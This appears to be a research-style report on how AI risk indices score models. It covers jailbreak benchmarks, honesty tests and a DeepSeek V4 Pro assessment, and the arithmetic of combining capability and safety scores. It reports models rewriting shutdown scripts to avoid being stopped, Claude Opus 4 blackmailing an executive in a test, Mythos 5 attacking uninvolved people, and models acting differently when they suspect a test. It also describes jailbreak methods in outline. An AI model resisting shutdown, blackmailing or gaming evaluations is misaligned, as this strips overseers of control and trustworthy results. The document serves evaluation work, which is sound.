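StrongReject, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measures how models respond when users try to disguise a request. The full set has 313 requests that a mainstream model should decline. A tester applies a jailbreak method to each one, for example by placing it inside a story, encoding the text or translating it into a language that safety training covered poorly. Concordia AI used 31 such methods.

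The Berkeley team designed the scoring to fix a fault in older tests, which counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. Many of those answers were vague or wrong, partly because a disguise that gets past refusal training can also confuse the model. StrongReject's AI judge therefore records whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The harmfulness of one answer is

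*h* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* is the rating for specificity and *c* the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0, a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1, and an answer with two ratings of 3 scores 0.5. Concordia AI turns the scale round so that higher is safer, and a score of 80 then corresponds to an average harmfulness of 0.2.

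That average could come from complete help in a fifth of attempts or half-useful help in two-fifths of them. Averaging over the methods also hides how much they differ. If six of the 31 methods worked perfectly every time and the other 25 never worked, the model would score 80.6. Concordia AI would count it among the better-protected models, yet anyone who knew one of the six methods could get whatever they wanted. The score on the single most successful method would better measure protection against a determined attacker, who will keep trying methods until one works.

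Most of StrongReject's requests also fall outside the domains that Concordia AI tracks, covering subjects such as fraud, hate speech, violence and illegal goods. Developers tend to guard more heavily against requests about biological weapons, so a mediocre StrongReject score may make a model's biological safeguards look worse than they are.

### Honesty as a stand-in for control

For loss of control, Concordia AI's first report relied on MASK, an honesty benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The test gives the model a reason to lie, for example by casting it as a company's press officer and having a journalist ask about an embarrassing fact. In separate conversations, testers ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model says without that reason. An AI judge then compares the answers and counts a contradiction as a lie.

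The comparison separates dishonesty from ignorance. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both settings is mistaken, but it hasn't lied. MASK's usual scoring doesn't count evasion as lying either, so a model that scores 80 lied in 20% of cases and may have evaded the question in many of the rest.

MASK measures only loosely how controllable a model is. In many of its scenarios, the operator's instructions create the pressure to lie, so a very obedient model could lie, score badly, and yet be easy to control. The test still has some value, because overseers cannot rely on the reports of a model that will state what it has elsewhere treated as false, whatever led it to lie.

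### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI has since tested loss of control more directly, and has also tested jailbreak attempts by an attacker who adapts. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, reports both tests for a single open-weight model, the August version ("0813") of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), DeepSeek also agreed not to review, change or block the findings. These terms are better than letting a company read an evaluator's text before publication and ask for cuts. Concordia AI still has an ordinary commercial interest, since an evaluator that sells assessments to developers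 will want further commissions. It also has a working relationship with Z.ai, whose model was one of the comparisons. Such commissions may become common in China. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, also in November.

The assessment covered the platform's four domains and added harmful manipulation, meaning influencing people covertly or towards harmful ends. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version (V4 Pro 0424), Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It tested the model through an API, without access to its internal workings. Some runs, but not all, used additional guardrails, which are protections around the model that supplement its refusal training.

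DeepSeek's model trailed the best closed and open-weight models in dangerous capabilities in all five domains. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. It beat the human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI judged that it might lower the knowledge barrier to tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It had considerable chemistry knowledge but did not match the strongest tested models on hazardous compounds. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

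Safety had improved substantially but unevenly since April. For example, the model avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor, but clearly less often than the other models.

Those gains shrank under adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads the model's responses and adjusts the next attempt. The model's safety performance fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Scores cannot exceed 100, so even a model that looked well protected against plain requests would have ended at about 60 or lower in every domain, and at about 35 or lower in the one with the largest drop. Both are far below the 80 mark.

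Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If Concordia AI measured the drops on the model without guardrails, they recovered at least 70% of the loss in biology but less than half in the domain where they helped least. That pattern would fit the attention developers give to biological weapons. Filters for a narrow, recognisable subject are also easier to build than filters for something like manipulation.

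In the loss-of-control tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In the best-known form of this test, an agent working through a series of tasks on a computer learns that the machine will soon switch off, and it has enough access to edit the shutdown script. An agent that does so may be treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its tasks rather than wishing to survive, but the reason makes little difference to an operator who needs to stop it.

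The 40% figure better reflects the model's propensity, because guardrails restrain a model from outside. The 12% figure is closer to what a customer with the same guardrails would see, and it is still a high failure rate for a control that is supposed to work every time. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar behaviour a month earlier. According to a Chinese AI-safety group, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

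### Lower capability and deployment risk

Concordia AI concluded from these results that lower dangerous capability does not necessarily mean lower deployment risk, which also depends on how much of a model's capability its safeguards let an attacker use. GPT 5.6 Sol, a closed and more capable model, offers a contrast. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's attacks, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

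FAR.AI had also tested the April version of V4 Pro, in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Although V4 Pro was less capable than GPT 5.6 Sol, it was probably more useful to such attackers because they could access nearly all of its knowledge. The August version is safer, so the gap with GPT 5.6 Sol has probably narrowed, but Concordia AI's results under adaptive attack suggest that much of it remains.

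The argument is weaker for harms that require skills the model lacks. V4 Pro, according to the same assessment, cannot run a complete attack on a live target, and no jailbreak will change that. Unlike a refusal, which works only on the prompts that trigger it, a missing skill protects against every prompt an attacker could write. Low capability is therefore a strong defence against the most demanding harms, but a poor one against harms the model is already capable of, such as helping a novice exploit a known flaw.

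### Old attacks and new ones

An index that uses the same 31 jailbreak methods every quarter can compare models fairly, but its list becomes outdated as attackers invent new ones. Developers can also train their models to resist the published methods, so a model's StrongReject score may rise without any improvement against new ones.

Old attacks are still worth running. In FAR.AI's test of the April version of V4 Pro, a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. A test using a fixed list of known attacks would have caught that. Failing such a test is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because anyone can copy a public attack, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are strong.

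Adaptive tests are closer to what a serious attacker would do, but they are harder to repeat. The result depends on how skilled the attackers are, how long they keep trying and whether they have met a similar model before. If Concordia AI's testers became better at jailbreaking between two reports, every model would seem less safe. A recurring index could limit this distortion by giving the attackers a fixed budget and retesting some older models each time.

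Testing only whether a model can be jailbroken no longer separates models well. The UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded both as broken and missed the improvement. FAR.AI captures such differences by estimating an attacker's costs, while Gray Swan scores the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. A cost is also easier to interpret than a score out of 100, because readers can consider who could afford it.

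### Mistakes by automated judges

Each model gives thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so AI judges mark most of them. A judge can mistake a polite, evasive answer for help, or miss the harmful instructions in a long answer that opens with a warning. Technical subjects are particularly difficult because marking the answers takes expertise, such as enough knowledge of chemistry to tell a working procedure from a plausible but wrong one.

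Judge errors pull refusal scores towards the middle. If a model actually refuses a share *r* of requests, and the judge misclassifies a share *a* of refusals as help and a share *b* of harmful answers as refusals, the measured refusal rate is *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b*. With both error rates at 5%, a model that refuses everything scores 95, a model that refuses nothing scores 5, and a model has to refuse about 83% of requests to score 80. These errors preserve the ranking if the judge is equally accurate for every model. That is a fairly large assumption, because models differ in style and a judge may classify some styles more accurately than others.

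Adaptive attacks make judge errors more serious because the attacking program often keeps trying until the judge reports a success, which may be the judge's mistake rather than the model's. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of attempts, and the errors are independent, a hundred attempts against a model that never complies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A tester who doesn't read the transcripts of reported successes could then report a safe model as unsafe.

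Better marking is possible but costs more. For FORTRESS, Scale Labs uses a panel of AI judges and a separate set of marking criteria for each prompt, and says that this is more reliable than general criteria or a keyword search. A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Judges that make the same mistake will agree on the wrong mark, so human experts need to check at least a sample.

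### Running a model without its guardrails

For a closed model, a tester who uses the public API faces roughly the same filters as an attacker would, so a single Safety Score makes sense, at least until the developer changes the filters.

An open-weight model needs at least two scores, one with guardrails and one without. Concordia AI found that, with guardrails on, the August V4 Pro was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer. Without them, it broke safety rules much more often than through the guarded API. A business that rents the guarded version can reasonably rely on the first result, but the second is the relevant one for misuse by someone who downloads the weights. An index that tested only the developer's own service could rank V4 Pro as safer than its downloadable weights warrant, even if the tests contained no errors.

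Even the unguarded runs do not test the worst case, because Concordia AI left the model's refusal training intact, and a user with the weights could remove that too. Testing the worst case would require modifying the model first, which takes more computing power and care than sending prompts to a server. An assessor might also reasonably hesitate to create an unprotected copy of a model that is good at biology.

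The gap between the two scores would matter less if the most capable models stayed closed. DeepSeek has said it may stop releasing all of its models openly and cited cyberattacks as one of its concerns, according to *AI safety* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, which credits Bloomberg. Weights already downloaded would remain in circulation.

### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model acts in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption. Concordia AI looked for it in the logs of the DeepSeek tests, found it frequently on two well-known benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and advised readers to interpret those results with care. This warning may apply to the 40% and 12% figures for rewritten shutdown scripts, both of which could be too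 low if the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

Both benchmarks had been public since 2025 and widely discussed online, so a model trained on recent text may well have read about them. In Anthropic's Agentic-Misalignment scenario, the model works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds compromising information about that executive. When Anthropic ran the scenario on Claude Opus 4, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This fits the worry that a model behaves better when it believes someone is checking, although something else in those runs could have caused both the suspicion and the restraint.

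If suspicion was the cause, a model could look much safer just by suspecting tests more often. A model that behaves as those figures suggest would blackmail in about 31% of runs if it suspected a test in half of them, but in only about 8% if it suspected a test in 96% of them. An index would show a large gain in safety, although the model would behave no better in a situation it took to be real.

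AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, describes the British institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of cases in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a careful model might also raise the question in ordinary work. Still, at that rate the institute had almost no runs in which the model did not consider it, and so very little to compare the other runs with.

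*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical study behind the post, examines the wider question of whether overseers can catch an AI agent when it does something undesirable. The researchers found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Testers often detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. If that text becomes less informative, they will miss more cases in which a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects a result.

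Anthropic also checks a model's internal states for awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test is connected to something the model does. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the level at which awareness shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness is common cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

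Models can also recognise a test without showing it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They examined the models' ability to distinguish a test from real use separately from their tendency to do so, and found that the models had the ability. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

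Bad behaviour in a test still counts when the model thinks the setting is artificial. During a cyber evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluation awareness thus weakens reassuring results much more than worrying ones, and the DeepSeek model's 40% remains concerning whatever the model believed.

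Models that recognise when they are being tested can distort some parts of a Safety Score more than others. Real requests for help with a weapon look much like the questions in SOSBench, so a model that refuses the test questions will probably refuse the real ones too. Tests of loss of control are more vulnerable because they rely on staged situations and on the model's own choices. Concordia AI described safety in that domain as stagnating in its report for the first quarter of 2026, and the underlying trend could be worse if newer models recognise more of the tests.

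Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect when it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. With that access, they can also adjust its internal states during a test, for example to suppress signs of that suspicion, and see whether its behaviour changes. Concordia AI's study of V4 Pro used only an API, so it could not do this. The developer of a closed model would have to grant the access, but anyone with the skill and enough computing power can download an open-weight model and try.

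## How capability and safety scores become one risk number

When Concordia AI tests a model, it counts different things, from multiple-choice questions answered to jailbreaks resisted. The publisher turns results like these into one number in four steps: it puts the benchmarks on a common scale, weights each one within its domain, calculates a capability score and a safety score, and combines the two.

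In its summary of the first report, Concordia AI names the two scores but doesn't give the formula that combines them or the benchmark weights. In the headline of its August update on version 2.0 of the platform, it announced that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold", without giving the value. The formula and weights of both versions, and the threshold in version 2.0, remain unconfirmed. The calculations below therefore use simple illustrative formulas, not reconstructions of Concordia AI's.

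GPT-5's low Risk Index in biology shows that the formula lets strong safeguards offset a good deal of capability. Many formulas have that property, and they can rank the same two models differently by risk.

Statisticians use the term "composite indicator" for a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining several measurements. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by Nardo, Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues, produced jointly by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It was written with country rankings in mind, but AI risk indices raise much the same problems. Nardo and colleagues treat scaling, weighting and combining as separate choices that each need a justification, and they advise publishers to check how much different choices change the results.

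### Putting the tests on one scale

The scores need adjusting even though most of the benchmarks already run from 0 to 100, because a point doesn't mean the same thing on each of them. One point on WMDP-Cyber is about 20 multiple-choice questions, while one point on CyBench is less than half of a hacking task.

Random guessing also produces different baseline scores, 25 on WMDP-Cyber and 0 on CyBench. The top WMDP-Cyber score in the first report rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, an increase of 28%. If a publisher subtracts the 25 points expected from guessing and rescales the rest to 0–100, the scores become 58.5 and 84.0, an increase of 44%.

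Another common method, min-max scaling, sets the worst model in the group to 0 and the best to 100:

scaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This makes each test use its full range, but a model's score then depends on which other models are in the group. In the US government's CyBench results, described earlier, scores ran from 16.7 for DeepSeek R1 to 73.5 for GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0, which would scale to 41. Without GPT-5, the highest score would be 49.5, and Kimi's 40.0 would scale to 71.

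If the end points of a recurring index's scale move, each strong new release lowers the scaled scores of older models, and the trend line mixes changes in the models with changes in the scale. The index can avoid this by fixing the end points in advance. But once models reach the top of a fixed scale, further progress no longer changes their scores, which is the problem of saturation again.

A publisher could instead express each score as a percentage of the human expert score. GPT-5's 71.5 on the DNA and protein test would become 91, because the experts scored 79. This is easier to explain to a policymaker than a raw score. However, a model that finds only 38% of the mistakes in laboratory protocols would get 100, because the experts also found only 38%. The WMDP tests have no expert score, so this method can't be applied to them. The scale also treats all skills alike, although matching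 an expert matters more for some than for others.

### Weighting the tests within a domain

The simplest capability score is a weighted average of the scaled results. With *n* tests, scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, it is

capability score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An equally weighted score still depends heavily on which tests the publisher happened to include. The plain average of the top scores on the three cyber tests in the first report rose from 49.8 to 73.2 over the year. (Different models may hold the three records, so this average isn't necessarily any one model's score.) Just over half of the rise came from Meta's exploitation test, which uses small programs and whose top score rose by 36 points. CyBench, the closest of the three to real hacking, contributed about a fifth. If CyBench counted for half of the score and the other two tests for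 a quarter each, it would account for about 35% of the rise.

Nardo and colleagues also warn about double counting, which happens when two tests measure nearly the same skill. One of the three cyber tests is a knowledge quiz, so under equal weights knowledge counts for a third. Adding a second quiz would raise that to half, even if nobody had decided that knowledge was more important.

Publishing the weights lets readers test such choices. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published its weights alongside the scores when it graded companies on how they identify risks. Its index covers companies rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same. Risk identification counted for 25% of the wider assessment. Within it, classifying known risks counted for 40%, looking for unknown ones for 20%, and everything else for the remaining 40%. The weights continue for several more levels. Whether a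 company's internal testers had the right expertise to spot new hazards counted for 25% × 20% × 70% × 30%, or about 1% of the whole.

Meta had the highest total for risk identification, 33%, against 28% for Anthropic and 27% for OpenAI. But it scored only 13% for classifying known risks, where the other two each scored 30%, and zero for looking for unknown ones. It must have scored about 70% on the remaining part to reach its total. If known risks had counted for 55% and the remaining part for 25%, Meta would have dropped to third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, and readers can see how much the ranking depends on the weights only because the institute published them.

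Meta's result also illustrates compensation, in which a good score on one measure makes up for a bad score on another. Every weighted average allows this. Nardo and colleagues give the example of two countries scored on four indicators, one with 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6 on all four. Both average 6. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is about 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that high income could not fully make up for poor health.

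Even the geometric mean probably overstates how well safeguards work. The lowest result is a better guide, as it is for jailbreak methods. A model might refuse 80% of plainly worded biology questions and 20% of technical ones. The arithmetic mean of those rates is 50% and the geometric mean is 40%, but an attacker who knows the technical vocabulary would face a refusal rate of only 20%.

How to combine capability scores is less clear-cut. If an attack requires every one of several skills, the weakest skill limits the attacker, so the lowest score is again the relevant one. If any one skill is enough to do harm, the relevant score is the highest. An average makes sense when each skill helps somewhat but none is essential. This may be true of an AI model that assists a human team, since people can do what the model can't.

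### Two models and two formulas

The final step, combining capability and safety scores, can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose model A scores 90 on capability and 80 on safety, and model B scores 40 on capability and 50 on safety. Both formulas below are illustrations.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability × (1 − safety/100) | 18 | 20 | B |
| Average of capability and (100 − safety) | 55 | 45 | A |
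| First rule, after an attack cuts safety by 50 points | 63 | 40 | A |

Under the multiplication rule, A's safeguards reduce its risk score to one-fifth of its capability score, so the stronger model scores as slightly less risky. Under the averaging rule, safeguards can lower only half of the index, so a model with a capability score of 90 can never score below 45, even if it refuses every harmful request.

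The rules also differ in how much the index changes when a score changes. Under averaging, an extra point of safety lowers the index by half a point for every model. Under multiplication, it lowers A's index by 0.9 and B's by only 0.4, because A has more capability for safeguards to contain. That seems right, and it gives the developers of the strongest models the most credit for better safeguards. An extra point of capability, however, raises A's index by just 0.2 and B's by 0.5, so a developer with good safeguards could add a lot of dangerous capability before the index rose much.

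In the third row, a successful attack lowers each model's safety score by 50 points, about as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro lost under adaptive attack. Model A is now much riskier than Model B. B has no safeguards left, but it also has little capability to misuse.

However, real attacks don't weaken every model equally, so the ranking can depend on which attacker the safety scores assume. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two models withstood the attacks and two did not. If A were like the first pair and kept its safety score of 80 while B's fell from 50 to 0, the multiplication rule would give risk scores of 18 for A and 40 for B, making B much riskier.

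### What multiplication assumes about an attacker

There is a good argument for multiplying. Suppose the capability score is the percentage chance that the model's help would work, and 100 minus the safety score is the percentage chance that it agrees to help. If the two are independent, their product is the chance that a single harmful request gets working help. That chance is 18% for A and 20% for B.

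An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again, though. Suppose that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting past the refusals, and that extra attempts do nothing to make the help itself better. The chance of getting working help in *k* attempts is then

(capability/100) × [1 − (safety/100)^*k*]

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% |
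| 10 | 80% | 40% |

With a second attempt, A becomes the riskier model. After ten, B's figure has almost reached its limit of 40%, because the attacker has got past the refusals and is limited only by the model's lack of skill. In practice attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse the same wording again. Still, multiplying scores based on single attempts gives relatively low risk figures to strong models with fairly good safeguards, which are the models a patient attacker would prefer.

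Multiplication also assumes that the safeguards stay in place. They may not, if someone steals the model or if the developer releases its weights. With a chance *p* that the safeguards fail entirely, the expected index becomes

capability × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − safety/100)]

When *p* = 0, this is the multiplication rule, and A scores 18 and B scores 20. The scores are equal when *p* is just under 4%. Anyone who thinks each model's safeguards have a 5% chance of failing completely should therefore consider A more dangerous.

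For an open-weight model, *p* could be far higher than that. Tse and colleagues warn that tests of whether safety training survives further training can overstate its durability. An index that multiplies by a safety score from the developer's own service would carry that overestimate into the result. For open-weight models, the capability score alone is arguably a better guide to the worst case than any combination of the two scores.

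The case for averaging is weaker because the result isn't a probability. Averaging does keep high capability visible when nobody is sure the safeguards will last, but it also produces some odd results. A model that can do nothing and refuses nothing scores 50, the same as a model that can do everything and refuses every harmful request.

Neither rule can correct for refusals that have already lowered a model's capability score.

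### What zero means, and what a percentage rise means

A model scores zero under the multiplication rule if it fails every capability test or passes every safety test, and under averaging only if it does both. A zero under either rule does not mean that the model poses no risk.

A model that refused all 500 biology requests in SOSBench would have a perfect score on that test. At the 95% confidence level, 500 refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% on similar requests. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would answer about 6,000 of them. A user with a new jailbreak could get answers much more often than average. By contrast, a zero in the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts would mean that the forecasters consider an event impossible.

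Percentage changes also depend on where the scale's zero is set. A rise from 20 to 27.6 is 38%, the yearly increase that Concordia AI reported for its highest biology index. If the publisher had added 20 points to every model's score, the ranking would be the same, but the rise would be from 40 to 47.6, or 19%.

Other changes of scale have a similar effect. A publisher could take the square root of every index, which would give the geometric mean of capability and lack of safety. The models' ranking would stay the same, but a 38% rise would become 17%. For the same reason, the 50% rise that Concordia AI reported for loss of control and the 17% for chemistry do not show that loss-of-control risk grew about three times as fast. The two domains also use different tests, and their scores have no common scale.

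The same caution applies to the "severalfold" rise in the August headline. If a model family's capability stays at 80 while its safety falls from 90 to 60, multiplication raises its index fourfold, from 8 to 32, while averaging raises it by a third, from 45 to 60. Multiplication turns small changes near the top of the safety scale into large ratios because the index depends on the share of harmful requests that get through, which can double or triple when it starts close to zero. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since four times as many harmful answers is a real change that averaging hides. But a reader needs to know which rule was used before deciding how alarming a severalfold rise is.

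### Setting a threshold

Setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much risk is too much. The most principled way to make it is to start from expected harm, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The publisher would decide how much expected harm is tolerable, estimate how much a model with a given set of test results adds, and set the threshold at the results where the added harm reaches the tolerable limit. Companies have not taken the first step. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the developers it assessed stated its risk tolerance as severity times probability. Estimating the added harm is even harder, because no one has good data on how often a model with a given biology score would help someone succeed in an attack.

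SaferAI also checked whether companies pair two kinds of threshold, one for a model's dangerous abilities and one for the safeguards it must have once it reaches them. Paired thresholds avoid the need for a combined number. For example, a rule might require a safety score of at least 90 for any model with a capability score above 70. Model A would fail because its safety score is only 80, while model B would pass because its capability is too low for the requirement to apply. The multiplication rule instead rated model B as the riskier of the two.

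A developer can also see what to fix from a pair of thresholds, but not from a single index. The weakness of this rule is that the safeguards it requires change abruptly at the capability threshold. A model with a capability score of 69 needs none, while one with a score of 71 needs excellent ones.

Combining the scores before applying a threshold limits which models can cross it. Under the multiplication rule, a model's index can never exceed 100 minus its safety score, because the capability score stops at 100 even if the model's abilities go far beyond what the tests measure. With a threshold of 50, no model with a safety score of 50 or more could cross it, however capable the model was. An index with saturated tests could therefore keep a very dangerous model under the threshold indefinitely.

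Tse and colleagues set thresholds by judgement. Their framework, which is separate from Concordia AI's platform, adopts "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger measures. To decide where a particular model stands, they consider four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what controls people will use the model
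- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible without additional safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues deliberately set no separate pass mark for each, and they give no formula.

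The same model can therefore be above the threshold in one year and below it in another. For instance, if laboratories that make DNA to order start checking every request for dangerous sequences, a given level of biology skill becomes less dangerous. A fixed threshold on a Risk Index cannot reflect that, because the model has not changed. Tse and colleagues also want a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a release reaches everyone from ordinary users to well-funded teams, and one team that removes the safeguards can share its version with all the others. An index with a single threshold for all models would have to account for that difference in the scores.

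Under their approach, two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was right. A numerical threshold is cruder but easier to check. It would make sense for crossing the threshold to trigger the fuller judgement instead of replacing it.

Fixed thresholds are particularly hard to use for cyber offence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk as inherently difficult to set in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while defenders repair old ones. An ability that counts as advanced today may soon be ordinary. If a publisher leaves its cyber threshold unchanged, more and more models will cross it, and crossing it will become less informative about each model. If the publisher moves the threshold,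 readers can't compare the results with earlier years, so it would need to publish results against both the old and new thresholds for a while.

Some thresholds are based on what other developers already do. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use in their products. A company that falls short therefore can't easily claim that the standard is impossible to meet. But current practice only shows what is feasible, and even the best safeguards in use today might be too weak for the models they protect.

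### Keeping the domains apart

Averaging Concordia AI's four domain indices into one overall figure would be simple, but it would defeat much of the platform's purpose by hiding a high index in a single domain. A model with an index of 80 in biology and 1 in each of the other three domains would average about 21, close to the average of a model with 20 in all four.

The geometric mean helped with the uneven country, but it makes the problem worse here. It gives the first model about 3 and the second 20, so the model with one extreme danger looks much safer. This happens because low values pull the geometric mean down sharply, and in a risk index low values mean low risk. A publisher that needs one overall figure would do better to use the highest of the four scores.

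Domains also require different responses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts AI risks into five areas and matches the response to their urgency and consequences. It prioritizes prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For damage that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment and thresholds set in advance. An average of a frequent, repairable harm and a rare, permanent one doesn't show which of these responses is needed.

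The group assessed how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators in six dimensions, and warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The warning is sensible, although people usually rank things that have scores.

Corrections for open weights are another reason to keep domains separate. Tse and colleagues apply their correction to misuse and accidents but not to loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes that risk worse than closed release does. If they are right, a publisher should adjust an open-weight model's biology and cyber indices but not its loss-of-control index, and it can't do that once the domains are merged.

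Even results that share a unit can measure different things. On Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. The average, 6.6%, combines the chance of a successful jailbreak with the share of tasks in which the model cheated, so it is not the rate of either.

### Comparing models without a formula

The Risk Pareto Frontier avoids the choice between multiplying and averaging the two scores. Concordia AI defines it as the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. It therefore contains the most worrying models, whereas a Pareto frontier in economics usually contains the best available options.

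Suppose there are two models besides A and B. Model C scores 80 on capability and 40 on safety, and model D scores 60 on capability and 70 on safety.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Multiplication rule | Averaging rule | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 18 | 55 | Yes |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20 | 45 | No |
| C | 80 | 40 | 48 | 70 | Yes |
| D | 60 | 70 | 18 | 45 | No |

C is more capable and less safe than both B and D, so those two are off the frontier. Any sensible formula rises with capability and falls with safety, so it will give C a higher risk index than either of them. A stays on the frontier because no model is more capable. The two formulas rank A differently. It ties with D for the lowest index under multiplication but ranks second under averaging, and the frontier doesn't resolve that difference.

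For the same reason, the model with the highest index in a domain is always on the frontier, whatever the formula. If another model were both more capable and less safe, it would have a higher index. Someone looking for the riskiest model can therefore rule out every model that isn't on the frontier before choosing a formula.

In Concordia AI's first report, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models. The report found that reasoning models were far more capable than the others but about equally safe, so the most capable model at any given level of safety was likely to be a reasoning model.

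However, a model can be on the frontier without being dangerous. The most capable model is always on it, even if its safeguards are excellent, and so is the least safe model, even if it can do very little. The frontier also doesn't measure how far behind it the other models are. A model just behind it could be nearly as risky as one on it, and a one-point measurement error can move a model on or off.

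The method still relies partly on weights, because the Capability Score and the Safety Score are themselves weighted combinations of tests. A stricter method would compare models on each test separately. The relative assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes come close to this. If a new model scores lower than an older one on every capability test, no set of weights can give it a higher capability score.

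Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% for chemical misuse, 2.9% for biological misuse and 0.8% for reward hacking, all lower than Gemini 4 Neon's figures. A score combining these three measures would therefore rank Astra as safer, whatever weights it used.

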